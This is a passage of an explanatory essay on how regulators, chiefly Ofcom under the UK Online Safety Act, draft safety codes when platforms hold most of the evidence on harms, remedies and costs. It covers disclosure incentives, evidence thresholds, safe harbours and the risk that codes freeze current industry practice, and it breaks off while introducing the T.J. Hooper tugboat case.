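# How regulators write safety codes when companies hold the evidence

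## What must a regulator know to write a safety code, and who knows it?

A safety code sets out what firms should do to keep a product or service from harming people. Such rules have long governed workplaces, cars and chemicals, and governments have lately extended them to online platforms and advanced AI. To write one, a regulator needs to know how much harm the product does, what causes the harm, which changes would reduce it and what those changes would cost. The firms that make the product usually hold most of that knowledge, and they will also bear most of the cost of whatever the regulator decides.

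In an invented example, a video platform uses a recommendation feed, a program that ranks clips by how likely each user is to keep watching. The regulator suspects that the feed leads teenagers who linger on dieting videos towards clips that promote eating disorders, and it is considering a rule that such clips must rank lower for users under 18. The platform has already tried this in an A/B test, giving the altered feed to one random group of users and the ordinary feed to another, so it knows how the change affected teenagers' viewing and its own advertising income. The regulator has complaints from parents, some screenshots, and a letter in which the platform's policy team says the change does little good and annoys users. The letter may be accurate, but the regulator has to decide on the rule without being able to tell.

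The example follows the real division of access in Britain in 2021. Neudert (2023), in *Regulatory capacity capture*, sorted platform data by how much of it the government could see. In this classification, the government could see none of the data on algorithm design, code and developers' A/B tests.

### Codes, duties and safe harbours

A code of practice normally lists measures, which are specific actions a firm can take to meet a general legal duty. For example, the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect their users from illegal content.

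Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act and writes its codes. The first edition of the codes covers illegal content such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, with one document for services on which users share content and another for search engines. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It organised the drafting of a code of practice for those developers, which independent experts wrote.

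Firms do not have to follow Ofcom's codes, but the Act gives them a strong reason to by making each code a safe harbour. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* explains that Ofcom must treat a provider that implements every applicable measure as complying with the duties those measures cover. A provider may take "alternative measures" instead, but it must then keep a record of what it did, explain how this meets the duty, and consider users' freedom of expression and privacy.

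The bargain only works if a firm can tell what it must do, so the Act requires measures to be clear and sufficiently detailed. Writing in that detail takes knowledge that Parliament doesn't need when it tells platforms to protect users. For example, a regulator needs a theory of how a feed works to tell platforms to rank certain clips lower for under-18s.

When Ofcom consulted on the safe harbour, several civil society groups pointed out that a provider could identify a risk in its own risk assessment, find no matching measure in the code, do nothing, and still count as compliant. The Online Safety Act Network, one of these groups, proposed adding a measure recommending that providers address every risk they identify. Airbnb worried that firms would adopt a prescribed measure for certainty when they might have invested in something better. Both complaints stem from the limits of what the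 regulator knows when it finishes drafting. The code omits any risk or better remedy the regulator does not know about, and the safe harbour still applies.

Codes must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm a measure prevents must justify its costs and its effects on rights. Ofcom therefore varies its demands with a service's size and risk. Measures on grooming and on detecting child sexual abuse material apply to high-risk services even when they are small, but Ofcom dropped some measures for smaller low-risk services after respondents sent evidence that the burden was excessive. Providers rate their own risk as high, medium or low for each harm, and the rating helps determine which measures apply. Firms' private knowledge therefore matters both when the regulator drafts the code and when each firm works out which parts apply to it. A regulator that can estimate neither the harm nor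 the cost will struggle to show that a measure meets the legal requirement of proportionality.

### Four kinds of knowledge

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) gives the fullest account of what regulators have to find out and why firms tend to know it first. Its examples come from American agencies, but its categories apply to a feed with little adjustment.

Of the things a regulator must know, outsiders are best placed to know how much harm occurs. Deaths, hospital admissions and car crashes leave public records, and government scientists or academics can study the general effects of a pollutant as well as any company can. They usually lack data on exposure, which covers who met the hazard, how often and in what dose. Firms get this information in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from customers' and workers' complaints. IBM, for instance,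 built a database that tracked the chemicals in its production processes, its employees' exposure to them and those employees' medical histories. In the case of the feed, a health service can count teenagers with eating disorders, but only the platform's logs show which of them saw which clips.

Causes are harder to establish. When Firestone tyres began to blow out, the US road safety agency had to work out how much was due to heat, underinflation, the tyre's design or manufacture, and the vehicle it was fitted on. An investigator can at least cut a tyre open. One of Neudert's interviewees, from a civil society organisation, said "We know what is in each pack of cigarettes", whereas every user of a social media platform sees something different and nobody outside knows why. But cigarettes have also been hard to analyse. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its laboratory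 to find out whether manufacturers added nicotine to them. Coglianese and colleagues report that staff repeated the tests hundreds of times and spent weeks looking for particles of mica that might have carried the nicotine, but learned nothing useful. The agency made much more progress once it found people who had worked in the industry.

Firms usually have an even larger advantage in knowing which measures work. Carmakers know the options for a safer car, and the operators of a plant that emits vinyl chloride know far more than any inspector about how to emit less. A platform can run a randomised comparison on its own users at any time. An outsider can watch what happens after a platform announces a change, but has no matching group of users who went without it.

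Firms hold almost all the information about what a safety code would cost. They know their production costs and how long a redesign takes, and they have a strong incentive to overstate both. Wagner (2004) notes in *Commons Ignorance* that official estimates of compliance costs depend in large part on figures from the regulated firms, drawn from data that nobody else can review. Costs also include side effects. Before requiring air bags, the road safety agency needed to know whether the bags would injure children and small adults, and whether higher car prices would keep people in older, less safe cars. A rule on feeds might lead a platform to demote lawful videos about recovery from an eating disorder along with the harmful ones, and the platform is best placed to say how often.

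A firm knows things about its product that the regulator does not, which economists call information asymmetry. The regulator knows nearly as much as the firm about outcomes that society already records, but far less about the effects and costs of a change that only the firm has tried.

### Getting firms to talk

Regulators sometimes obtain damaging information from industry, and Coglianese and colleagues use a simple game to explain when. Once one firm reveals a hazard or a cheap remedy, the regulator can use that knowledge against every firm in the sector, so the firms share an interest in staying silent. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for two firms, A and B. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better for the firm.

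| What the firms do | Both prefer silence | B gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A stays silent, B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| A reveals, B stays silent | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When both firms prefer silence, neither gains by revealing first, since 10 beats 8. They stay silent as long as each trusts the other to do the same. In the right-hand column, B does better to reveal, whatever A does. It gets 11 rather than 10 if A is silent, and 6 rather than 0 if A reveals. A can foresee this, so it reveals too and gets 4 instead of 0. Suspicion alone may be enough, because a firm that fears its rival has B's payoffs will also want to reveal. A regulator can also change the payoffs. If B got only 9 by breaking silence, a favour worth 2 would raise that to 11 and make revealing better than staying silent.

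The regulator can therefore look for firms or individuals whose interests already differ from the industry's, or create a difference with rewards and penalties. The paper's best example of a firm with different interests is S.C. Johnson. In the 1970s, while other American aerosol makers were opposing a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, it announced that it would stop using them. It had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and had little to lose, and its announcement showed officials that a ban was feasible. For a rule on feeds, the equivalent would be a platform that already ranks the harmful clips lower, or one that earns little from its feed.

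Employees who talk to regulators risk losing their jobs and being shut out of the rest of the industry, and firms that do so risk losing allies. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that competitors tried to delay the company's new construction after it cooperated with regulators.

The same paper compares six tactics for getting information from firms: tying approvals to disclosure, compulsory reporting, rewards, voluntary requests, formal proceedings such as public hearings, and informal contact. Compulsion gives firms a strong incentive to answer, but the regulator must already know what to ask, firms seldom volunteer anything beyond the question, and an incomplete answer is very hard to detect. An amnesty at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives some idea of how much firms leave out. For five years, the agency waived penalties for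 companies that handed over studies of toxic substances they had previously failed to disclose, and it received 11,000 studies. Some companies said the reporting rules had been ambiguous, which may be true, but the EPA had still gone without the studies.

In their comparison, only informal contact, such as telephone calls, corridor conversations and long-standing relationships, rates highly for both strategies. It takes few resources, lets a regulator reward candour discreetly, and hides the source from retribution. From these ratings, which are their own judgement supported by cases and interviews, they conclude that regulators need some secrecy, and that laws pushing all contact with industry into the open have a drawback that lawyers have overlooked. But secrecy can also hide a bad bargain between a regulator and a company. An off-the-record tip is also hard to use in a public code. It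 can help the regulator decide what to ask formally, but the regulator can hardly cite it as the reason for a measure.

### Knowledge that nobody has produced

In the game, firms hold the information and choose whether to release it. Wagner argues, in an article on American environmental law, that firms often deliberately avoid acquiring it. The article's starting point is that, as of 1984, no toxicity testing existed for more than 38,000 toxic substances in commerce, about 80 per cent of the total.

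Part of the explanation is commercial, Wagner argues, building on the work of the legal scholar Mary Lyndon. Safety research is expensive and seldom conclusive, and customers do not pay for safety claims they cannot check. A study that finds cancer in rats permanently damages a product's reputation, while a study that finds none shows only that the product did not cause one disease in one species.

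The law also gives companies reasons not to study their own products. People who sue for injury generally have to prove that the product caused it, and the manufacturer's own research may supply the proof. The EPA has to justify its rules with evidence, so it tends to regulate the best-studied substances first. Manufacturers of pesticides and toxic substances must report any bad results they find. Wagner cites tampon makers as one of several examples. When US health officials linked tampons to toxic shock syndrome in 1980 and asked the manufacturers for safety research, they received almost none. Evidence in a later lawsuit showed that Johnson & Johnson had received 150 serious complaints over five years, and the court found that, up to the trial, the company had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection.

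Companies do investigate hazards when they stand to lose more from ignorance than from knowledge. The EPA assumes by default that even the smallest dose of many carcinogens does some harm, so new research can only improve a manufacturer's position, and industry has paid for a good deal of it. Makers of breast implants likewise funded studies after juries began to find against them.

Unlike chemical companies, platforms constantly experiment on their products for profit, but they still choose what to measure. They are certain to measure watch time but, by Wagner's reasoning, may not measure exposure to harmful clips. The platform in the invented example was perhaps unusual in doing so.

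Firms can also give a regulator more material than it can process. Wagner (2011), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, observes that nothing in American administrative law regulates the flow of information into an agency or ensures that other participants can keep up with it. Courts developed several doctrines to keep official decisions transparent, but these unintentionally reward whoever can overwhelm the process with issues and technical detail. Wagner calls the result information capture, in which an agency has extensive files but still lacks the facts it needs.

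### What British officials could see

Neudert looked for these problems in the making of the Online Safety Act. The study used 33 interviews with 34 people, held between March and December 2021, while the bill was in draft. Eight interviewees came from regulators, eleven from government and parliamentary committees, five from technology companies and ten from civil society and academia. The study compares the state and the platforms on four resources: information, authority (the legal or practical power to make others act), treasure (money) and organised expertise (professional staff with relevant knowledge).

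Civil servants struggled to find the evidence that the government's own rules for policymaking require, and one described an "information vacuum". They had no access to design data and low access to engagement statistics and individual moderation decisions. They had somewhat better access to information from terms of service and transparency reports, which are public, but interviewees thought these unclear or incomplete. Platforms regularly refused requests for data, including specific requests about how their policies affected anti-vaccination content. Two interviewees said that platform staff had given different policymakers conflicting information, depending on what each wanted to hear. There were also signs that platforms swamped officials with information. They volunteered a great deal about content that was harmful but legal, the most contested part of the bill. Lorna Woods, a law professor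 who had given evidence to the government, saw this as a deliberate "muddying of the waters".

Money was less of a complaint. In 2021 the government set aside over £110 million to pass and implement the law, which many civil servants considered adequate. Meta had reportedly spent $13 billion on trust and safety worldwide since 2016, but Neudert warns against concluding much from the comparison, because a regulator pays for oversight while a platform pays for moderation.

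These are the perceptions of people mostly on the government side, which matters more for the claim that platforms withheld data on purpose than for the finding that officials did not have it. The interviews also predate the Act, which Neudert expects will let the government draw on what platforms know, provided that Ofcom uses its authority. Officials' unease about informal contact with platforms is harder to resolve through legislation. One official worried about "being captured or being seen as captured", because platforms could discuss specifics with an authority that nobody else could match. Coglianese and colleagues, however, recommend this kind of contact.

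Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against writing fine-grained rules for technology because legislatures and agencies cannot gather the vast, local and changing information these rules require, and will end up relying on the largest companies. Dickinson would instead rely mostly on general law, such as liability for injury and the law against fraud, which courts can adapt case by case. The other authors describe a similar information problem, but Wagner's point about lawsuits is a difficulty for Dickinson's solution, because an injured person must also prove what caused the harm, usually with fewer resources than a regulator has. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, though, and this has sometimes helped regulators as well as plaintiffs. When the FDA was building its case on cigarettes, it used internal company papers that had come out in lawsuits brought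 by smokers.

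## What evidence did Ofcom require for the UK online safety codes?

Ofcom drafted its first online safety codes before it received the Online Safety Act's powers to gather information from platforms. Parliament had allowed 18 months for the first two phases of the work, and Ofcom opened its consultation on illegal content in November 2023, less than two weeks after the Act became law. Campaigners have argued ever since that Ofcom wants too much proof before it will recommend anything, while platforms complain that it tells them too precisely what to do. Ofcom has answered both criticisms by citing the Act's requirements.

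### The tests in the Act

Section 41, in Part 3 of the Online Safety Act 2023, governs the codes and lists the duties they serve. These cover illegal content, children's safety, tools that give users more control, democratic and journalistic content, and systems for reporting and complaints. Section 49 creates the safe harbour. Schedule 4 sets the tests for individual measures. Providers must be able to work out which parts of a code apply to them. Measures must be proportionate, technically feasible, clear and detailed, and Ofcom must consider whether they suit providers of different kinds, sizes and capacities.

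Ofcom needs some evidence to apply these principles, though they don't specify how much. It can hardly call a measure proportionate without some idea of what the measure achieves and costs. The easiest way to show that a measure is technically feasible is to find a company that already uses it.

Schedule 4 sets extra tests for "proactive technology", which means software that identifies content, profiles users or analyses their behaviour. Ofcom may recommend such software only for certain duties, such as those on illegal content and children's safety, and only if satisfied that its use would be proportionate to the risk. Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the software is, except for age checks. It may not recommend using the software to analyse content that users communicate privately.

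### How Ofcom weighs a measure

Ofcom considers five factors before it puts a measure in a code:

- how common and how serious the harm is
- how well the measure combats it
- what the measure costs, directly and indirectly
- how it affects privacy and freedom of expression
- what risks the measure itself creates

Ofcom weighs these against one another, decides which services the measure should apply to, and considers the combined effect of all the measures.

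Ofcom has the most evidence when it assesses harm. Its Register of Risks collects evidence on how each kind of illegal harm arises online, although it acknowledges gaps in the evidence linking specific harms and characteristics. Ofcom could also draw on surveys. According to its *Overview, scope and regulatory approach*, which accompanied the children's codes of April 2025, 59 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds reported encountering potentially harmful content over a four-week period.

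Ofcom has much less evidence on how well measures work. It looks at whether services of different types and sizes already use a measure and whether the measure is technically feasible. It tried to quantify the benefits but could do so only to a limited extent, mainly because it lacked robust quantitative evidence. One respondent had asked it to quantify the costs, benefits and risk of harm for every measure. Ofcom generally put no monetary value on psychological and social harm, but says it gave such harm significant weight.

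Ofcom based its cost figures on salary estimates and other assumptions, and it assessed the burden on each service rather than on the whole industry. It also counted indirect costs, such as income lost when a safety feature makes people use a platform less. High costs do not automatically rule a measure out. Ofcom accepts that a measure may drive some services out of the UK, and that this may benefit users if those services cause serious harm and will not or cannot address it.

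Several civil society groups thought that Ofcom still gave too much weight to companies' costs and too little to victims. The Online Safety Act Network said Ofcom had also failed to consider victims' rights. Ofcom replied that it starts from the position that users should be protected, and that it can act on a harm without proof that the harm infringes a human right. It counts protection from harm among a measure's benefits, then considers whether those benefits justify any interference with other people's rights. But it does this only for measures it has assessed. Ofcom acknowledges that victims' rights may also be at stake where it recommends no measure, but says the Act does not allow it to recommend one without an impact assessment.

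The last factor covers ways a measure might backfire. For example, users who see crisis warnings too often may learn to ignore them. Platforms also block links using lists of web addresses that host child sexual abuse material, and offenders might obtain such a list and use it to find the material.

A measure can therefore fail for lack of evidence even when nobody disputes the harm. Ofcom says it may know that a risk exists without knowing which measures reduce it or what side effects they have. For example, a survey can show that many teenagers see clips promoting eating disorders, but it cannot show whether ranking those clips lower would help. Ofcom says this problem is especially acute for measures that involve surveillance, banning users or proactive technology.

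### What current practice can prove

Ofcom says some measures in the codes push the whole industry to improve, while others set out what some providers already do and push other high-risk services to do the same.

Existing use of a measure is good evidence that it is feasible and gives some indication of its cost, but it is weaker evidence that the measure works. A platform may keep a reporting button for years without learning whether it makes anyone safer, or may learn this and not publish it. Some respondents objected when Ofcom described providers' existing methods as "good practice", because they thought providers often fell short of the standard needed to address illegal harms.

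Ofcom assessed the cost of a measure to providers that would have to introduce it, leaving out firms that already had it in place. Those firms can comply at almost no extra cost, so including them would make the measure look cheap. Ofcom calls this a more rigorous test of proportionality. The approach is sensible, but it does not help with a measure that no provider has introduced, because Ofcom has no record of its use to consult.

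The strength of the evidence also affects how Ofcom words a measure. Where it has clear evidence that one action works best, it names the action, such as hash matching for child sexual abuse images. The software converts an image into a short digital code and compares it with the codes of images already known to be illegal. Where the result matters more than the method, Ofcom specifies the result. Search engines, for instance, should make sure that illegal content they know about either disappears from results or appears lower down. Where the technology is still changing, Ofcom tends to use general wording that leaves more to the provider.

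A few measures make firms produce evidence that Ofcom lacks. The first codes recommend that certain platforms also collect safety metrics when they test changes to their recommendation feeds. If this measure covered the video platform in the earlier example, the platform's A/B test would have to record some effects on safety. Under Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol*, a 2026 decision on how platforms should prepare for emergencies, providers are to analyse how well their own protocol worked once each crisis is over, and keep the analysis. Ofcom notes that it could then formally request it. Measures like these are easier to justify than a redesign of the feed, and could later produce the evidence needed to justify that redesign.

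### Did Ofcom set the bar too high?

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, told Ofcom that the regulator had adopted "beyond reasonable doubt", a standard of proof more common in criminal law than in regulation. The Online Safety Act Network objected to Ofcom leaving measures out because evidence was "limited". Both wanted Ofcom to apply the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify action before the science is settled. Under their approach, Ofcom would recommend some measures even with minimal evidence that they work.

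5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, complained of a "fixation" on evidence from providers at the expense of evidence about what reduces harm. It later addressed the consequences in its *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), where it accused Ofcom of concentrating on content and its removal without requiring safer design. Before the draft children's codes appeared, the Children's Coalition had warned in *Enforcing the Online Safety Act for Children* (2024) that codifying current industry practice would not be enough. The Online Safety Act Network (2024) supported the coalition's analysis in its response to those drafts.

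In January 2024 an Ofcom official gave the critics some support by saying that voluntary principles would, for a time, go further than the codes. A few providers also told Ofcom about measures they were already taking that had no equivalent in its proposals. Some respondents feared that the safe harbour might lead such firms to roll back existing protections.

Ofcom denies that it set the standard of evidence too high, and says it applied the threshold that the Act and the general principles of public law require. A court can overturn a regulator's decision if, for example, it is irrational or ignores something relevant, so a weakly supported measure might not survive a challenge. Ofcom also says it sought the best available information from any source, including industry, civil society groups, academic research and people with experience of online harm. It blames the thin evidence in some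 areas on the sector's short history of regulation and on having drafted the 2023 proposals without information-gathering powers.

Ofcom says some of its measures rest on limited or indirect evidence and "logic-based rationales", because the technology changes quickly and people need protection now. For example, a regulator can reasonably expect a company to manage risks better if a named senior person is accountable for them, even if no trial has shown this.

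Ofcom also defended its approach on grounds of speed. The safety duties on providers could not take effect until the first codes were in force, so consulting further on a more ambitious package would have left users without the new protections for longer. Ofcom decided to confirm most of its 2023 proposals largely unchanged and add to them later, a strategy it calls iterative. The NSPCC, a children's charity, supported parts of this strategy but wanted future versions to be more ambitious.

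The comparison with criminal law goes too far, because Ofcom openly used several logic-based rationales and no court would convict on one. But this does not fully answer the campaigners, because the measures they most wanted would change how feeds and friend suggestions work. Those changes affect lawful speech and companies' income, so Ofcom needs to know more about their effects before it can call them proportionate. Governance measures raise fewer of these difficulties, so under the same evidence threshold Ofcom can end up recommending a change to governance but not a change to design, even if the design causes more harm.

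The criticism from 5Rights is harder to dismiss. Ofcom's list of sources shows that it consulted widely, but not how much weight it gave each source. Platforms hold most of the evidence on efficacy and cost, so even a regulator with no bias towards industry would rely on them for two of Ofcom's five factors.

### Too prescriptive, then too vague

Google, Meta, Pinterest, Reddit, Roblox and TikTok were among the companies that found some of the proposed measures too prescriptive. Several wanted higher-level measures that would give them more flexibility. They argued that detailed instructions go out of date quickly and suit some services poorly. Several charities also had concerns about prescriptive measures, warning that companies would tick boxes and that industry standards might fall. Some campaigners and at least one platform, Pinterest, suggested that Ofcom specify outcomes instead.

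Ofcom acknowledged the tension but said that codes written in general terms would not meet the Act's requirement for detail. It rejected the Online Safety Act Network's proposed measure on addressing every identified risk for the same reason.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a much looser measure, which it called principles-based. It wanted certain relatively large platforms to investigate whether suitable software existed for detecting fraud, grooming, child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide, and to use it if so. Ofcom would supply criteria for judging the software but no numerical targets.

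Graham Smith, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, criticised the plan in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025). Smith's main concern was the trade-off between recall, the share of illegal posts that the software catches, and precision, the share of flagged posts that are illegal. In an invented example, 1,000 posts in a million are illegal, and the software catches 900 of them but also flags 9,000 lawful posts. Its recall is 90 per cent, and it flags fewer than one in a hundred lawful posts. But its precision is about 9 per cent, because lawful posts are so much more common that even a small error rate produces ten wrong flags for every correct one.

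Under the proposal, each provider would decide what balance was "appropriate" and what proportion of flagged posts a human should check. Ofcom conceded that the effect on freedom of expression could vary significantly between services. Smith argued that human rights law requires users to be able to predict whether a platform will block their posts, and that they could not do so under the proposal. Smith also argued that a court would struggle to judge whether the interference was proportionate, and questioned Ofcom's own conclusion that it was, because Ofcom had set no acceptable level of error.

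Smith acknowledged that Ofcom was in a difficult position, since it also has to avoid prescribing a particular technology. A lack of data probably made this worse. To set a defensible limit on false positives, Ofcom would need to know what error rates the available tools achieve on real services, and the companies that run those tools are best placed to measure them. Ofcom left the balance to providers, which let it propose a measure without those figures but also without the detail that would have made the measure predictable.

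### Exposure after July 2025

Ofcom published its codes for protecting children in April 2025, and the duties took effect that July. In May 2026 it released the first results of a survey comparing children's experiences before and after the duties took effect. LBC reported that about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 said in November and December 2025 that they had experienced harmful content online, a similar share to March and April of that year. Personalised feeds remained the most likely source, named by 35 per cent in the later survey and 37 per cent in the earlier one.

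These results are disappointing for the codes, but they do not show that the measures fail. The second survey took place only four or five months after the duties began, when platforms may not have put every measure in place. Children may also have become better at recognising harmful content, which would hide a real improvement. Ofcom cannot separate these explanations with a before-and-after survey. It would need to know which platforms changed their feeds, when they did it and what their young users saw afterwards.

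Ofcom had meanwhile asked the largest platforms what they intended to do. In March 2026, Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap, TikTok and YouTube to demand stronger protection for children, according to *Protecting children online*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures* reports that Snap, Meta and Roblox promised more measures against grooming, such as tighter contact settings and controls on direct messages.

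TikTok and YouTube made no significant commitments on their feeds, which they said were already safe for children. Ofcom said its evidence suggested otherwise. In replies reported by DESIblitz, YouTube said it worked with child safety experts to provide age-appropriate experiences, and TikTok said it was "very disappointing" that Ofcom had not recognised its existing safety features.

Anyone with a test account can check whether a stranger can message a child, but outsiders would find it much harder to check a claim that a personalised feed is safe. Ofcom's survey gives the regulator grounds to doubt the platforms' assurances, but it would need other evidence to decide which change to the feeds would help.

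### The decisions of 2026

In December 2024 Ofcom held back several ideas because it wanted more assessment and evidence. They included bans on people who share child sexual abuse material, hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, and wider use of automated moderation. It also dropped a 2023 proposal to detect some kinds of fraud by searching for keywords. The first code for platforms where users share content therefore contained only two recommendations on proactive technology, hash matching for images and link detection, both for known child sexual abuse material.

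Most of these ideas returned in the June 2025 consultation, along with new ones. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), a statement published in May, added hash matching for intimate images before the other measures. Ofcom also brought forward its decision on crisis response, and announced the remaining decisions on 16 November in *Online Safety* (2026). The table compares the main proposals with the outcome.

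| June 2025 proposal | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hash matching for intimate image abuse | Added in May |
| Hash matching for terrorism content | Added in November |
| Blocking users who share child sexual abuse material | Added in November, covering child sexual exploitation and abuse content more broadly |
| Software to find child sexual abuse images not previously identified | Added in November |
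| Keeping suspected illegal content out of recommendation feeds | Added in November for children's feeds |
| Software to detect fraud, grooming and the encouragement of suicide | Absent from the measures announced in November; consultation on a "broader range of harms" due in spring 2027 |

The November package also extends hash matching for child sexual abuse images to more services and makes clear that this measure covers pornography sites that carry users' content. Under the package, certain providers should impose sanctions on UK users who share illegal content. Providers that do not want to apply the anti-grooming protections to everyone should use highly effective age checks to find the accounts that need them.

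The measure on feeds appears narrower than the 2025 proposal. As Smith described that proposal, platforms would have kept potentially illegal posts out of recommendation feeds until moderators had cleared them, and not only for children's accounts. Ofcom's November announcement does not include another 2025 proposal, to limit how people can interact with children's livestreams. By then the government had decided to go further and ban livestreaming for under-16s, as DSIT's *June progress statement* records.

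Ofcom's announcement does not link any of these changes to a particular study or dataset. One known contributor is the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Its head of policy said in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) that the charity's evidence had helped shape the new codes, and called hash matching "tried and trusted". That helps to explain why hash matching features so heavily. It has a long record of use, its costs are fairly easy to estimate, and it searches only for copies or close variants of material already identified.

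Software that looks for new abuse images has to judge material that nobody has classified, which makes errors harder to avoid. Ofcom recommends it anyway, so the regulator does not always require a long record of use. The severity of the harm was probably a major reason. Abuse may also be easier to judge from an image alone than fraud or grooming, which often depend on context, such as who is writing to whom and what happens outside the platform. Smith had raised this objection to automated detection in general, and it applies especially to fraud and grooming.

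DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists a new code for the software for unidentified images, alongside amendments to four existing codes. None of the November measures is in force yet. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the online safety minister, Ian Murray (2026), told Parliament that it has 40 days to object, after which Ofcom may issue the codes and the measures take effect 21 days later. The earliest they can take effect is therefore mid-January 2027. If the consultation planned for spring 2027 includes fraud detection, Ofcom will have asked for views on the subject three times since 2023.

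## Why do codes tend to stop at what firms already do?

Ofcom's first codes recommended hash matching, which platforms had used for years, but did not recommend redesigning recommendation feeds. This does not necessarily mean that feeds are less dangerous, because firms had a public record with hash matching but not with feed redesign.

### How practice becomes a ceiling

A regulator can, by sensible steps, end up treating current practice as a ceiling, with a code that asks for no more than some or most firms already do. It wants proof that a measure works before putting it in a code. The best proof comes from running the measure on a real service with real users, which only the firms that own those services can do. If no firm has tried the measure, that proof does not exist, and the code leaves the measure out.

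Suppose the video platform in the earlier example had never tested its altered feed. Nobody would know whether ranking the harmful clips lower helps teenagers. The platform could probably find out within weeks, but a good result would give the regulator grounds for a rule that might reduce the platform's advertising income. The platform therefore has little reason to run the test and even less to publish the results. 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom must rethink Online Safety Act illegal harms code of practice* warned that relying on technical evidence, which companies control, could worsen online safety in the UK.

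A code can also require much less than the best current practice. One firm's success may depend on its size, its engineers or its data, so regulators can more easily defend requiring a practice that half the industry shares.

Revising a code may not move it beyond what firms already do. Once a safe harbour is in force, a firm that follows the code has no legal reason to experiment, so the regulator may find little new practice to draw on when it writes the next version. In February 2024 the Online Safety Act Network warned that Ofcom's early choices would build limits into the regime that later versions were unlikely to fix.

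Ofcom has nevertheless recommended software to find previously unidentified abuse images, and some measures that it justified partly by logical argument. So a code can include an untried measure if the harm is grave enough or the reasoning simple enough. Regulators find it hardest to go beyond what firms already do when recommending design changes, because the effects are difficult to predict without a trial.

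### Five firms and a safe harbour

In another invented example, five firms of equal size remove 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the scam adverts on their services, an average of 46 per cent. The regulator sets its code at 40 per cent, which three of the five already manage. If the two best firms carry on as before, the average rises to 52 per cent. If they cut back to what the code requires, it falls to 40 per cent, and users are worse off than without a code.

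The table shows what happens at other levels, assuming that every firm at least complies.

| Code requires | Average if better firms stay put | Average if they cut back to the code |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 40% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

With the code at 40 per cent, the two worst firms have to improve by a total of 30 percentage points, while the two best could fall by a total of 60 and still comply. If the best firms fall by 30 points in total, the overall gain disappears. A code set above the current average of 46 per cent would raise the average even if every firm did only the minimum. But to set the code at 60 per cent, the regulator would have to show that a firm now removing 20 per cent could remove three times as much at a reasonable cost.

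Because of the safe harbour, the firm removing 80 per cent can be sure that removing 40 per cent would satisfy its general legal duty. It may still stay at 80, because advertisers dislike scams, another country's law requires more, or dismantling a working system costs money. Firms also differ in size, so if the best performer serves most of the country, a cutback there does more damage than the simple average suggests.

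### Warnings of rollback

Both companies and charities warned Ofcom that the safe harbour would give providers no incentive to go beyond the codes. They included Airbnb, Booking.com, Barnardo's, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation. Some respondents feared that providers would withdraw existing protections.

Google and the trade association techUK feared that Ofcom would penalise firms for taking "alternative measures" instead of the ones in the code. Meta asked for more than one way to qualify for the safe harbour on a given measure. Ofcom recognises that some providers would rather have the safe harbour than risk non-compliance.

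Ofcom replied that Parliament had created the safe harbour and left it no discretion over this, and that providers can do more than the codes recommend. It also amended its governance measures so that providers' accountability, reporting and audit processes cover residual risk, the risk that remains after a provider has taken every measure in the code. It told providers to expect the codes to become more demanding over time. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* said that Ofcom had "broadly dismissed" the concern, and warned of a race to the bottom.

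Ofcom is right that the law lets firms do more than the code requires. Its critics accepted this but asked why a firm would choose to. The governance changes may help a little, since they could alert a senior manager to a proposed cutback, but the manager could still approve it.

It is difficult to prove that a code caused a rollback. In January 2025, about three weeks after Ofcom published its first codes, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations of its rules. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to complain. Critics had predicted roughly this pattern, in which a firm keeps its detection systems where the law is strictest and cuts them back elsewhere. But the codes were not yet in force, and Meta said the change was meant to reduce moderation errors and allow more speech. To attribute a cutback to a safe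 harbour, an outsider would need the firm's removal rates before and after the cutback and its internal reasons for the decision.

### The case for following practice

Despite these risks, a regulator has good reasons to start with what firms already do. When one firm already uses a measure, its experience provides evidence of feasibility and cost for the others, and reveals side effects that nobody would have predicted. This evidence makes the measure easier to defend in court.

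Regulators can also move faster by following existing practice, which was part of Ofcom's defence of its first codes. Ofcom expected the codes to raise protection particularly for users of smaller, medium-sized and riskier services.

Those gains can be large. In the five-firm example, the worst firm leaves 80 of every 100 scam adverts online before the code and 60 afterwards. Its users therefore face a quarter fewer, even though the best firm learns nothing from the code.

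The argument for basing codes on what firms already do is strongest when firms differ widely, because the regulator can then bring the worst firms closer to the rest. It is much weaker when every firm has the same risky design. If all the large platforms rank clips by how long they expect people to watch, the regulator can learn little from comparing those platforms about a feed that ranks clips some other way.

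### When custom is no defence

American courts have long had to decide whether a firm is careful enough if it does what its competitors do. The best-known case began in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York and a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The government's weather service had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug received it. The only radio receivers on board were the masters' personal sets, which were not working. Only one coastal towing line routinely supplied its tugs with radios.

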